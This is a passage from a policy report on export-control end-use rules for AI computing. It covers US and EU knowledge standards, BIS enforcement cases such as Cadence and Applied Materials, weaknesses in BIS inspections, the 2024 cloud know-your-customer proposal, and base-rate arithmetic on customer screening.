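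One careful provider might accept this explanation because new investor-funded companies are common in AI, reputable lawyers have addressed the point that matters, and the contract lets the provider close the account. Another might notice that the lawyers relied on their client's documents and that the company still has not named the investors behind its Cayman Islands parent. It would apply for a licence or turn the customer away. Both providers have asked questions and considered the answers, but they disagree about whether the letter explains the red flag, and the guidance does not specify how good an explanation has to be.

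They could disagree even if they read the letter in the same way, because they may have had different experience with earlier customers. Suppose that, among young companies asking for this much computing power, the first provider has found one in twenty to be a front for a Chinese parent, and the second has found one in four. Both think the evidence is four times as likely to come from a front as from an honest company. The first provider's odds that the customer is a front rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. The second provider's rise from 1:3 to 4:3, or about 57%. Both reason soundly, but only the second now thinks the customer is probably a front.

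The regulations give no figure for "high probability", so it is unclear whether 57% qualifies. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard. Under that wording, the second provider would clearly have had knowledge. BIS did not adopt the change, and the definition in force in August 2026 still uses "high probability".

An is-informed letter naming the customer would end the disagreement, because both providers would need a licence whatever odds they had estimated. Without such a letter, a provider can still get the government to decide by applying for a licence. But an application takes time, and a customer in a hurry may well go to the provider that accepted the lawyers' letter.

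### Awareness and suspicion in the European Union

The EU regulation separates levels of knowledge that the United States combines in one definition. Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence if its national authority has informed it that an unlisted item is or may be for a restricted use. This resembles the US is-informed letter. If nobody has informed the exporter but it is "aware" of such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also pass national laws that require a licence when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a restricted use.

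Awareness appears to be a higher bar than high probability. The European Commission interpreted the word as positive knowledge in its 2024 guidelines on surveillance exports, so a possibility of misuse is not enough, but it also expected exporters to take steps to find out. "Grounds for suspecting" is probably a lower bar than the American one. The provider at 17% might have grounds to suspect the Singapore company without being aware of a high probability of misuse. Member states can choose whether to adopt this test, so exporters in different states can have different duties on identical facts.

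The European procedure requires less of a seller, which must report what it knows and leave an official to decide whether the export needs a licence. An American seller must work out for itself whether the facts trigger the licence requirement, and can break the law by getting the answer wrong. However, the European rule would probably not stop the Singapore deal. Article 4 is mainly about exporting items, and a Chinese parent company does not by itself trigger it. Military use in China may not trigger it either, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration and member states have differed over whether it counts.

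### The objection that the standard is too vague

Critics of the American test argue that a company cannot obey a rule if it can't tell when the rule applies. Export Law Blog objects that the definition does not establish when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something, or whether everything any employee knows counts. BIS's guidance partly answers this by stating that an employee's knowledge "can be imputed" to the firm, but it leaves open when it will be. For example, a cloud company's sales team may know who a customer's investors are while its engineers know what the machines are doing, and nobody has put the two together. GW Thompson Law asks whether an outside tip-off gives a company knowledge when it may never have read the message.

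Morgan Lewis, which advises companies on compliance, accepts that many of these judgments will by their nature be wrong. It recommends a written "high probability" protocol so that staff at least apply the same criteria to every customer. This would make each provider's decisions more consistent, but different providers could still disagree about the same customer. Officials who review a decision will also know how the deal turned out, which the provider did not know when it decided.

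The usual reply is that a precise standard would be easy to design around. A Chinese company that needs a thousand B200s, for example, could stay below the threshold in § 744.24 by renting 250 from each of four unconnected providers, since each block would come to only 9 million TPP. An exhaustive checklist of red flags would have the same weakness, because front companies could read it and arrange to have a two-year-old website, a plausible technical lead and a preference for monthly payments. An open-ended standard lets officials hold a seller responsible for failing to notice a warning sign that isn't on any list.

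This is a good reason to keep the list of warning signs open, but a weaker reason to leave sellers unsure how much checking is enough. BIS's 2004 proposal also included a safe harbour, which would have protected exporters who followed set steps when they met a red flag. Dishonest customers could have prepared for those steps too, so the safe harbour would have weakened security somewhat. But it would also have let careful sellers know when they could stop asking questions, which the current guidance does not do.

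## The enforcement record of catch-all controls

BIS has rarely penalised a company only for misjudging what an unlisted customer would do. In most published cases, the government had already named the customer or restricted trade with the customer's country. Past penalties are therefore probably a limited guide to how much checking BIS expects from sellers.

### What made the sales illegal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, summarises eleven settlements with companies from November 2024 onwards. Four were about parties on the Entity List, six were about exports to Russia or Iran, and one was about false statements in export paperwork. Ten of the eleven included a fine. These fines add up to $108,070,105, which matches BIS's total for civil export penalties that year, so they were the only ones. Judging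 by BIS's summaries, none of the ten cases rested on an end-use rule alone.

BIS accused only four of the eleven companies of acting with knowledge of a violation. It brought most of the other cases under strict liability.

The table adds some cases from other years.

| Company and year | Customer or recipient | Why the sale needed a licence | What the company knew | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
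| Patriot 3 (2021) | Russia's Federal Guard Service | Military end-user rule | BIS had emailed it about the rule | $200,000 |
| Seagate (2023) | Huawei | Entity List | It knew the customer but misread the rule | $300 million |
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | SJ Semiconductor | Entity List | Its screening missed the recipient | $500,000 |
| Alpha and Omega Semiconductor (2025) | Huawei | Entity List | BIS alleged knowledge in 11 of 15 charges | $4.25 million |
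| Cadence (2025) | A Chinese military university | Entity List | Staff had ample evidence of who the customer was | $95.3 million |
| Applied Materials (2026) | The Chinese chipmaker SMIC | Entity List; for one charge, an is-informed letter | It knew the customer but misread the rule | $252.5 million |

Patriot 3 is the only company in the table whose case rested entirely on an end-use or end-user rule in part 744, with no listing involved. The Virginia supplier of military equipment sold $329,760 worth of "jet boots", which propel a diver under water, for export to Russia's Federal Guard Service in October 2014 (Crowell & Moring, 2021). BIS had restricted exports to Russian military end users the month before and had emailed the company about it. The emails proved that Patriot 3 knew about the restriction. The customer was a state security service buying under its own name, so nobody had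 to prove that Patriot 3 had identified a hidden buyer.

The Applied Materials case adds one charge, out of 56, that rested on an end-user rule alone. That brings the total to one whole case and one charge among the fiscal 2025 settlements and the cases in the table. Older examples may exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) groups its published cases under headings such as "Military Controls" and "WMD Controls", but these are a poor guide to how many cases depended on end use. Princeton University, for example, appears under weapons of mass destruction because it shipped animal pathogens that were themselves on the control list.

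Even when a party is listed, an exporter can fail to look closely at the deal. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries sent 74 shipments of silicon wafers, worth about $17.1 million, to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company on the Entity List. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, SJ Semiconductor was a third party that a customer had chosen to assemble and test the chips, and GlobalFoundries' screening system failed to check it. Coastal, a smaller supplier, sold $400,088 worth of brushes and related products to two subsidiaries of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, mostly through distributors. BIS alleged that Coastal had no formal compliance procedures or did not know that it needed a licence, according to Arnold & Porter (2026), and imposed a $1.7 million penalty. Both companies could have avoided enforcement by searching a public list for everyone in the deal.

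### Cadence and the customer called CSCC

The Cadence case comes closest to the problem of the Singapore company with undisclosed owners, because the customer's name was on no list. Cadence Design Systems, based in California, sells hardware and software for designing chips. Its Chinese subsidiary began supplying Central South CAD Center (CSCC) in 2002. *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), identifies CSCC as an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in the TianHe supercomputers, which it believed were used in nuclear weapons work. It added the name CSCC to that entry only in June 2022, so for more than seven years a search for that name would have found no match.

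Cadence's own records contained much better evidence. Sales staff in China referred to the university in letters inviting CSCC's engineers to training abroad. A sales representative's 2017 expense report named the customer as CSCC and, in two places, as the university. The customer's address on file, 54 Beiya Road, does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

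Engineers also had evidence. In May 2020 they supervised the installation of equipment at the university's north gate. One technician described a site as a "military based campus", and another explained that the customer had no internet access there because of strict military rules.

The finance department also came across the problem, because CSCC paid late. In April 2020 a vice president asked whether anyone had seen CSCC's accounts. A credit manager replied that Cadence had reviewed CSCC's credit since 2011 without ever obtaining financial information, and that there was "literally nothing about them in English" online. A colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. The vice president suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and the Chinese subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million of products. Finance staff had treated the missing information as a credit problem and had not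 told the people responsible for export compliance about it.

Senior managers had a more specific clue. In August 2016 the vice president for the Asia-Pacific region wrote that CSCC designed chips for TianHe, the supercomputers that BIS had cited when it listed the university. The vice president later personally approved two sales to CSCC. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter of assurance that no prohibited end use or end user was involved, but sales continued for another 20 months.

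Cadence had a compliance system. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* records that Cadence's export control officer emailed staff the day the university was listed to say that sales to it would need a licence. But employees in China hid CSCC's identity from compliance staff. The people selling to CSCC, who were best placed to judge the customer, earned commissions for meeting sales quotas and so had a financial reason to keep quiet.

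Cadence's American lawyers found the warning signs in September 2020, when they began closer checks because the military end-user rule had changed, and they stopped sales to CSCC. Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that one employee called "the same customer". It moved software and chip designs to Phytium before ending the arrangement after a further internal review. BIS added Phytium to the Entity List a few days later.

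BIS counted 56 illegal sales and loans to CSCC, worth about $45.3 million. It imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million, and Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay criminal penalties of nearly $118 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so Cadence owed a little over $140 million in total, about three times the value of the sales and loans.

### How far "high probability" reaches

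Because the university was on the Entity List, BIS could have relied on strict liability. Instead, it accused Cadence of acting with knowledge in 57 of 61 charges and quoted the full definition of knowledge, including "an awareness of a high probability". Morgan Lewis describes the settlement as the first of its kind to rest on that wording, and considers the new emphasis on the full definition the most important trend in export enforcement. Most of the end-use rules that might catch a cloud provider require proof of knowledge, so BIS would need the argument it used against Cadence in a case where the customer was unlisted.

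The facts were unusually strong, however. Employees had written the university's name in their correspondence, and in the criminal case Cadence admitted that staff knew CSCC was an alias. The settlement confirms that a company cannot ignore such evidence just because it is spread across several departments. It gives much less guidance to a provider that has done its checks honestly and still puts the odds that a customer is a front at 17%, or even 57%. No judge has decided how high those odds must be for a provider to be liable, and BIS did not need to decide this to settle with Cadence.

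### Companies that knew the customer and misread the law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* concerns sales to SMIC by an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment that knew who its customer was. On 25 September 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials an is-informed letter requiring a licence for certain exports to SMIC, because it saw too great a danger that the equipment would serve military purposes in China. The company's trade specialists passed this on to senior executives the same day. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

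Applied Materials had already been discussing a way to keep selling. It would start building ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon, in Massachusetts, then ship the unfinished equipment and remaining parts to South Korea for assembly and testing before sending the equipment to SMIC. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told employees they needed "to go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan. The first such shipment was recorded as complete in SMIC's order book in March 2021, and 53 more followed by June 2022.

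Applied Materials' trade specialists believed that the work in South Korea made the machines foreign products, outside the EAR. They used the "substantial transformation" test, which comes from customs law and does not appear in the EAR. BIS concluded that the machines had remained American. It fined the company $252.5 million, the legal maximum and exactly twice the value of the equipment in the 56 charges. Applied Materials had a compliance programme and had applied to BIS for more than 1,100 licences, including over 100 for SMIC, so inexperience does not explain the mistake. It also stood to lose sales of more than $1 billion a year if SMIC turned to foreign competitors.

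One charge concerns an attempted shipment on about 8 November 2020, before SMIC was listed, when only the is-informed letter applied. The other 55 are based on the Entity List. BIS made a judgment about military end use in September and turned it into a list entry within three months. After that, the legality of a sale did not depend on the company's or the government's view of SMIC's purposes.

The Seagate case also resulted from a misreading of the rules. BIS fined the hard-drive maker $300 million in April 2023, its largest stand-alone penalty, for selling more than 7 million drives to Huawei. In August 2020, BIS had extended the controls on Huawei to more foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Seagate's two main competitors stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate continued because it thought only the last stage of manufacturing counted. The two largest penalties therefore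 provide little evidence about whether companies can identify a disguised customer, but they show that a seller under commercial pressure can convince itself of a convenient reading of a complicated rule. The same danger exists when a rule requires the seller to interpret a customer's answers.

### When someone lies to the seller

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over servers made by Super Micro, an American company whose machines contain advanced AI chips. According to the indictment, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of Super Micro, plotted with Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

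Prosecutors still have to prove these accusations. The case depends on controlled hardware going to China without a licence, so prosecutors do not have to establish what the Chinese buyers wanted to compute. If the accusations are true, a stricter customer questionnaire would have helped little, because at least one senior executive of the seller helped arrange the front companies.

Sometimes the customer deceives an honest seller. JD Supra describes how VTA Telecom made false statements to a vendor to conceal a defence-related use in Vietnam, and the vendor relied on them when it applied for export licences. BIS penalised VTA, which should reassure sellers because it suggests that BIS will pursue a customer who lies when the seller had no reason to doubt the customer's account. But such penalties work best when the customer is within reach of American law, and they would do little to deter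 a front company in Singapore that dissolves itself after four months of training a model.

### How BIS looks for violations

BIS learns of some violations from companies, informants and intelligence, but it also inspects. In a post-shipment verification, an export control officer visits the customer to check whether the goods are there and being used as intended. BIS compliance specialists then use the officer's results to rate the check and send it to their supervisor to close. The rating is "unfavourable" if the officer found diversion or unauthorised use, and "unverified" if the customer refused access or the officer could not find the goods.

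These visits are rare relative to the volume of trade. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, against about 9.3 million exports, or roughly one visit for every 14,600 exports. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because most of those exports were presumably harmless and BIS chooses to check the ones it considers risky. Even so, checking 1% of the exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024 would have taken nearly 18,000 visits. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks worldwide, in 73 countries, and only 54 took place before shipment.

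The inspector general also found that BIS had lost track of many visits it had approved. Ninety-nine of the 642 were still open in its case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The other 76 had stayed open past BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors, partly because the software could not flag overdue checks and a supervisor had to look up each one by hand. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations for closer supervision.

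In 13 of the 76 late cases, staff had failed to add Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results to an internal watch list, so those parties' later orders may have escaped extra scrutiny. An earlier audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, on exports to Russia and Belarus, found similar weaknesses in how BIS chose shipments to check, rated the results and followed them up. These failures occurred in cases BIS had already decided to check, and they are harder to excuse than a shortage of inspectors.

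BIS has grown, but so have its responsibilities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that Congress had given BIS too little money, that BIS made too few checks in countries known for passing American chips on to Russia, and that the bureau's charges and fines were too weak to improve compliance. BIS has asked for 40 more export control officers abroad for fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq, but Miller & Chevalier (2026) describe significant staff turnover since the start of 2025, which may undo some of the benefit of new posts.

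### What the rise in penalties means

BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar year 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Civil penalties alone rose from $10 million to $108 million. The Cadence settlement accounts for 88% of the civil penalties in fiscal 2025, so the increase is weak evidence of a broader change in enforcement. Torres Trade Law quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that administrative penalties in 2026 had already doubled compared with the year before, but the Applied Materials fine is enough to explain that increase by itself.

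Indictments are a better measure of activity because one large company cannot dominate the count. They rose from 112 to 162, an increase of about 45%. But they are still a poor measure of how well sellers judge their customers. BIS's 65 convictions in fiscal 2025 include cases involving guns smuggled to Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and false paperwork for stolen vehicles.

The size of a fine affects whether it deters. Suppose a seller earns a 30% profit on an illegal sale and would pay a fine of twice the sale price if caught, as Applied Materials did. If the seller cares only about money, the sale stops being worthwhile once the chance of a fine exceeds 15%. GlobalFoundries paid about 3% of the value of its shipments. At that rate, the same seller would profit even if BIS caught every sale. Real companies also worry about legal fees, their reputation and the loss of export privileges,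 and GlobalFoundries' violation appears to have been a screening failure rather than a calculated gamble. But the arithmetic helps explain why the Commerce Department (2026) told Congress it would welcome a discussion of the right level of penalties. Its enforcement arm had a budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties.

### Why so few cases concern end use alone

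There may be few penalties because sellers take the end-use rules seriously and turn away suspicious customers or apply for licences. The Cadence case provides some evidence for this, because a change to the military end-user rule prompted the checks that exposed CSCC, even though BIS charged no one under that rule. But a rule can also encourage a company to look for a way round it, as when Applied Materials responded to the prospect of the same kind of restriction by planning a new route through South Korea. Kessler says that too many businesses used to treat export controls as "a cost of doing business". He has an interest in making the past look lax, but his description fits poorly with strong deterrence.

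BIS may fail to notice most violations. Cadence sold to the university for over five years after the listing, and the company's own lawyers spotted the problem. The inspector general's findings also support this. Detecting a forbidden end use should be even harder than detecting a listed customer, because an inspector can match a name to a list but may need technical expertise to recognise a missile simulation.

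BIS may also find violations that it cannot prove. It needed years of emails, expense reports and site records to document what Cadence's staff knew about a customer whose campus they had visited. A provider that took a weak explanation at face value would leave far less evidence. BIS issued 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, about 40 for every company settlement. Some of the letters may involve end-use cases that were too weak to charge, but the annual report does not break them down by rule.

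Different evidence would support each explanation. If deterrence works, inspections of randomly chosen customers should turn up few forbidden uses, and sellers should be able to document the business they refused. If BIS is missing violations, more inspections should produce more cases. If BIS finds suspected violations but cannot prove knowledge, its files should contain many end-use investigations closed for that reason. The published figures are not enough to test any of these explanations. BIS reported 1,840 checks for fiscal 2025 but not how many failed, and because it selects risky shipments to check, the failure rate would not represent exporters in general anyway.

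Of the three explanations, weak detection seems the best supported by the available evidence, and difficulty of proof probably contributes. A more mundane reason is that when BIS becomes worried about a customer's purposes, it can put the customer on the Entity List, as it did with SMIC and Phytium. Any later case then no longer requires proof of end use or knowledge, so officials with limited staff would prefer that route. The end-use rules then mainly cover the period before a listing, and they produce few penalties even if they influence many sales.

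### Cloud and model providers

None of the fiscal 2025 settlements or the larger cases described here penalised a cloud or model provider for misjudging what a remote user would do with its service. BIS announced the rule aimed most directly at such judgments, its control on remote access to AI chips, only on 15 November 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that it is unclear how officials will measure whether enforcement succeeds. The rule's newness does not fully explain the lack of cases, because BIS has held since 2009 that a cloud company can need a licence if it knows that its service will assist a missile project.

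Software companies with cloud businesses have paid penalties for other failures. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to BIS and the Treasury, mainly over software and services that reached sanctioned or listed parties in Russia and other countries. Many of the sales went through resellers, and Microsoft often lacked full information about the final customer. Its screening also missed some names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters and some companies owned by sanctioned parties. The German software company SAP paid more than $8 million in 2021, after users in Iran downloaded its software and used its cloud services. Both cases depended on who or where the users were, so the government did not have to show what they were doing with the software.

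Cadence had a smaller problem of the same sort. It had procedures for cutting off customers that BIS added to the Entity List, but gaps in its systems let three of them, including Huawei and SMIC, keep downloading software. Most of the software was useless without licence keys, which Cadence did not supply, but BIS still charged the downloads as violations under strict liability. A cloud provider that closes a listed customer's main account but overlooks a second login could face a similar charge.

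Providers have no comparable end-use case to learn from, and inspections designed for goods may not produce one soon. An officer who visited the data centre in Norway to check on a thousand B200 chips would find them in their racks and running, as the exporter had promised. To learn whether the Singapore company was training a shipping model or working for a Chinese AI developer, the officer would need the provider's customer files and usage records, and perhaps someone to interpret them.

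## What end-user checks cost and whom they wrongly stop

A provider must compile customer files before an inspector can consult them. It pays for the staff and software, loses some sales while it checks customers, and takes on legal risk. Customers give up private information, and some lawful customers fail the check and lose access. The fullest public debate about these burdens followed a January 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities.

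### The 2024 customer-identification proposal

The proposal grew out of two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators arrive. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also covered foreign customers who train large models. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two in a draft rule for American cloud providers and their resellers at home and abroad.

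Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme and collect every prospective customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. If the customer was not a US person, the provider would also have had to verify the customer's identity. For a company, it would have had to verify the foreign "beneficial owners" too, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25% of it. BIS left the method to the provider, which would have had to reach a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. The provider would also have had to plan for failed checks, including how to help legitimate customers who could not pass.

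The 25% test covers individual owners, so it would not always have revealed a customer's ultimate parent. Five owners with 20% each would all fall below the threshold, and a subsidiary of a Chinese company with thousands of shareholders might have no individual who owned 25%. The provider would then have had to look for whoever exercised "substantial control", and BIS was still asking for comments on what that phrase meant. The provider could have verified every individual the rule covered and still not known that the parent's headquarters were in China.

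Providers would have certified each year that their programmes were up to date, and told BIS how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer and how often they had refused to open an account. BIS could have learned from those counts how many customers the checks stopped, but not how many of those customers were lawful.

Finally, a provider would have had to report any transaction that it knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. BIS defined "knowledge" much as the EAR does but postponed defining "large model" in technical terms.

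BIS received 522 comments on the proposed rule, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The law firm expected a final rule to follow. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still lists the rule as proposed. By then Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the reports on training, but the identity checks are based mainly on the 2021 order.

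### Staff, software and delay

BIS estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide largely because BIS did not know how many firms the rule would affect. The low figure assumed about 25 core providers, while the high figure added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

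BIS assumed that an employee would need 20 minutes to check each new account. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group of cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, puts the cost of those 20 minutes at $39 and says BIS assumed 100 to 1,000 new accounts per firm per year. If all 1,837 firms checked 1,000 accounts each, the total would be about $72 million, or roughly 40% of BIS's top cost estimate. The trade group considers 1,000 accounts far too few for a company that signs up website owners.

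BIS's estimate also leaves out the price of new software, because BIS based all seven cost headings on the hours and wages of managers and lawyers. Its figure for the government's own costs also contains a mistake. Two officials each spending ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, would cost just over $1 million, but BIS gives $409,200.

One member of i2Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. Existing sign-up systems collect what a provider needs for billing and were not built to read passports or compare faces with photographs. The estimate is weak evidence about the whole industry, because it comes from only one member of a group that wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, but it covers the software that BIS left out.

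The trade group also cites a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo, a company that sells customer-checking software. The banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each review and took between 31 and 210 days. Nearly all had 500 to 3,000 people on this work, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even if 500 people completed 4,000 reviews, each would do only eight a month, which suggests these were long examinations of business clients. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who wants to host a blog.

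They may be a better guide for the Singapore company that wants a thousand B200 chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting them for four months would cost about $8.6 million. A $4,500 review would add 0.05% to that. For a customer paying $5 a month for a small server, the $39 check would equal nearly eight months of revenue.

If the provider kept the Singapore company's thousand chips idle during a 31-day review, it would lose about $2.2 million in rent, and a 210-day review would last longer than the rental. The provider could rent the chips to someone else in the meantime, but then the company would probably look elsewhere. Small customers are hard to check because there are so many of them. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that few countries have widely used electronic identity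 systems. Staff would have to judge scanned documents from all over the world, in many languages, without meeting the customers.

### Lost sales, legal risk and privacy

Several commenters predicted that foreign customers would leave for providers outside the United States. ITIF argued that many foreign companies already worry about American officials accessing their data, and would not want those officials to know what they were training. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but shared this concern about the training reports. They advised BIS to persuade allies to adopt similar reporting before requiring it of American firms. The risk is probably real, since both supporters and opponents of the checks saw it, but neither side gave figures for how much business would move.

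Verification requirements could cut off some users who pay nothing. Several cloud companies give small businesses and charities free protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) warned that providers could no longer afford to offer many of these free services if they had to verify the users.

Providers faced legal risk partly because it was unclear when they had done enough to comply. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties, and i2Coalition asked for safe harbours that would define what was enough. BIS offered an exemption to providers with good programmes for detecting abuse. But CCIA objected that BIS could revoke it at any time, without notice or appeal, so a cautious company might build the identity programme anyway, even if it thought its own methods worked better.

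Filing the training reports could also have made a provider violate the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars companies that offer computing or storage to the public from giving the government customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, pointed out that the reports would have contained such records, including names, addresses and means of payment, and concluded that BIS could not override the statute with a regulation (CDT 2024). The objection applies to routine reporting. Officials could still have demanded a particular customer's records through the usual legal process.

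Identity checks on foreigners also require information about Americans. A provider cannot take a customer's word that it is American, because a foreign hacker would say the same. CDT notes that a driving licence does not prove this, since foreign visitors can get one, which leaves documents such as a US passport or a green card. Providers would probably keep copies to show auditors. CDT asked BIS to require providers to destroy the copies promptly after verifying that someone was a US person.

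Foreign customers would have had even less privacy because providers would have had to keep their records for two years after the account closed or its owner last used it. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on human rights in the technology industry, warned that such records attract government demands and hackers. The danger is greatest for people such as dissidents, who may use a foreign server because their own government is looking for them.

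These burdens might be justified if the checks stopped many attackers. A presidential advisory committee of telecommunications and technology executives concluded in 2023 that they probably would not. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) relied on the committee's report when it asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. Hackers can use stolen identities or buy accounts that someone else has already verified. Feldgoise and Dohmen accepted that the checks would miss some hackers but thought the checks would deter others and help identify those who remained.

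The objection about stolen identities is strong for small accounts, which a hacker may need for only an afternoon, but weaker for large amounts of computing power. Someone can rent one server with a stolen credit card but would struggle to negotiate an $8.6 million contract that way. A restricted company that wants a thousand chips is more likely to use a front company with genuine papers, which would pass an identity check.

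### The comparison with banks

American officials suggested banking as a model. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks identify their customers and send reports to the Treasury's financial-crime office. Reports of cash transactions above $10,000 are automatic, while suspicious-activity reports require judgment, much as list-based controls differ from catch-all controls. In fiscal year 2023, financial firms filed about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports.

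Many of the alerts that banks examine produce nothing useful. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wanted lighter rules, surveyed 19 large American banks about their work in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Law-enforcement agencies followed up with the bank on a median of about 4% of the reports. That figure understates how many reports proved useful, because investigators can search them without telling the bank. The roughly 15 million alerts that the banks themselves examined and dropped are stronger evidence of unproductive checks.

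Some banks avoid the work of checking customers by closing accounts. Nearly 80% of the banks that the Government Accountability Office surveyed near the Mexican border closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons connected with money-laundering risk. That figure does not measure how many of the customers were lawful, but a bank can close an account without establishing that anyone committed a crime.

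Cloud providers resemble banks most in their incentives. Both earn money from customers whom the government wants them to examine, and both may be penalized for accepting the wrong one. Both also have to identify who owns shell companies, and American bank rules use the same 25% threshold for beneficial owners.

The comparison with banks is weaker on evidence. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, but ITIF argues that cloud providers generally have no access to their customers' content. The law also protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicious-activity reports they file, and ITIF found no such protection for cloud companies. It adds that banks' reports go only from firm to government, while stopping a cyberattack requires information to flow both ways. Export controls also require this two-way exchange.

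A bank that suspects a customer can often file a report and keep the customer. Similarly, the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to report training runs but let it continue the rental. Under a catch-all control, reporting a forbidden use does not allow the seller to proceed, so a seller has more reason than a bank to turn away a customer it has doubts about.

### Why most flags can be wrong

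Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 50 are restricted users. Its check flags 95% of the restricted users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are invented, but they describe a good check. It would flag about 48 restricted users and about 1,000 lawful customers, so only about one flag in 22 would be right. Most flags would be wrong because lawful customers outnumber restricted users by almost 2,000 to one. If there were only five restricted users, about one flag in 210 would be right.

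A provider can improve these odds by checking flagged customers a second time, or by checking only its largest customers.

| Procedure | Restricted users caught, out of 50 | Lawful customers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all 100,000 customers | 48 | 1,000 | 5% |
| A second, independent check of equal quality on those flagged | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| A second check that catches 90% but repeats a fifth of the false flags | 43 | 200 | 18% |
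| One check on the 500 largest customers, if 40 are restricted | 38 | 5 | 89% |
| The same, if only 10 of the 500 are restricted | 10 | 5 | 66% |

The independent second check works very well in the table, but real checks are rarely independent. If the first check flags a lawful company because its parent is in the Cayman Islands, a second check of the same ownership papers will probably flag it too. The third row is more realistic for a provider that repeats its questions. To get closer to the second row, the provider would need a different kind of evidence, such as a visit to the customer's office or information from the government.

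The second check also costs far less than the first, because it covers only about 1,050 customers. At $4,500 each, their full reviews would cost $4.7 million, or about $100,000 for each restricted user the first check caught. Giving every customer the same review would cost $450 million.

A size threshold helps if restricted users tend to be large customers. Companies training advanced models probably are, because they need a lot of computing power, but hackers probably aren't. The November 2026 rule on remote access has such a threshold. If restricted users split their work among several providers to stay below the threshold, the result is closer to the last row of the table, where most flags are still right but the provider misses 40 of the 50 restricted users.

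Feldgoise and Dohmen considered a computing threshold imperfect but probably the best option for finding large training runs. It would flag more models than anyone could review if set too low, and miss smaller models with worrying capabilities if set too high. Officials would also have to keep adjusting it, because developers have a commercial reason to train the same model with less computing power.

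### Who gets turned away

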